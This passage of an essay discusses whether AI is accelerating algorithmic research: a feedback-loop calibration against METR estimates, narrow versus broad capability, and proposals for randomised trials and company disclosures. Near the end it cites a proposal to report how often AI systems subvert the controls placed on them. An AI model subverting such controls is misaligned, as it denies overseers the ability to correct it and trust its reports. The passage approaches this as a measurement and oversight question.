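METR's later evidence fits it less well. A loop of 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the long-run pace to between 1.1 and 1.25 times the old one. That is below METR's interval but within the range it got from alternative methods. At METR's main estimate, the loop would need to be about twice as strong, not five to ten times. Naam could still be right if most of the acceleration is a one-off gain. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had also predicted something close to Naam's numbers, a speed-up of only 1.15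 to 1.3 for the year.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that the acceleration behind the twofold figure may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and not to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Benchmarks consist mostly of well-specified tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capability, which feeds back into research on algorithms, from broad capability, which makes AI useful to the rest of the economy. Broad capability accelerates only if

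(response of dA/dt to A) + (change in the pass-through from A to broad capability) > 1

The second term is the percentage change in the pass-through when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The pass-through is how strongly broad capability responds to efficiency. Suppose the first term is 1.2, so algorithms are accelerating. If each 1 per cent gain in efficiency also weakens the pass-through by 0.3 per cent, the sum is 0.9. Algorithms would then keep accelerating while growth in broad capability slowed.

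The pass-through could weaken because AI can generate its own training data for easily checked work but not for messy work. For this reason, Naam expects superhuman AI in fields such as formal mathematics and parts of coding, but not superhuman judgement everywhere else. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, but they think it could spread. A system that is good only at improving algorithms might discover methods that let models learn from very few examples, which would help with messy work as well.

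A narrow loop might also end the way other growth spurts do, when the messy parts of research, such as choosing a direction, hold back the rest. According to KSL, METR thinks AI systems cannot yet make major contributions on their own to the parts of model training that matter most. Anthropic's researchers told METR there were "signs of life" that this could change soon.

### Measuring the loop directly

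The least certain number in the calibration is how much research effort rises with capability, and a laboratory could measure it. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial in which some teams get a better model than others. Consecutive models are often too similar for such a trial. To reach the threshold, a one-point difference would have to raise research effort by 15 per cent, which is hard to detect among a few dozen teams. If the laboratory gave some teams a model about 4.5 points weaker, the threshold would correspond to a halving of their research effort. A trial could detect an effect of that size much sooner, although the teams using the weaker model would lose time.

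Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI systems produce, and how company spending is split among people, experiments and inference. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies report compute's share of their research spending, along with measures such as how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them. A company could release most of these figures without revealing how its methods work, which was the risk McCandlish saw in publishing METR's evidence. The figures on researchers' time could help identify the next bottleneck. If researchers came to spend nearly all their time checking AI work, it would probably be human review, and further gains in capability would do little for research until AI systems could check the work too.
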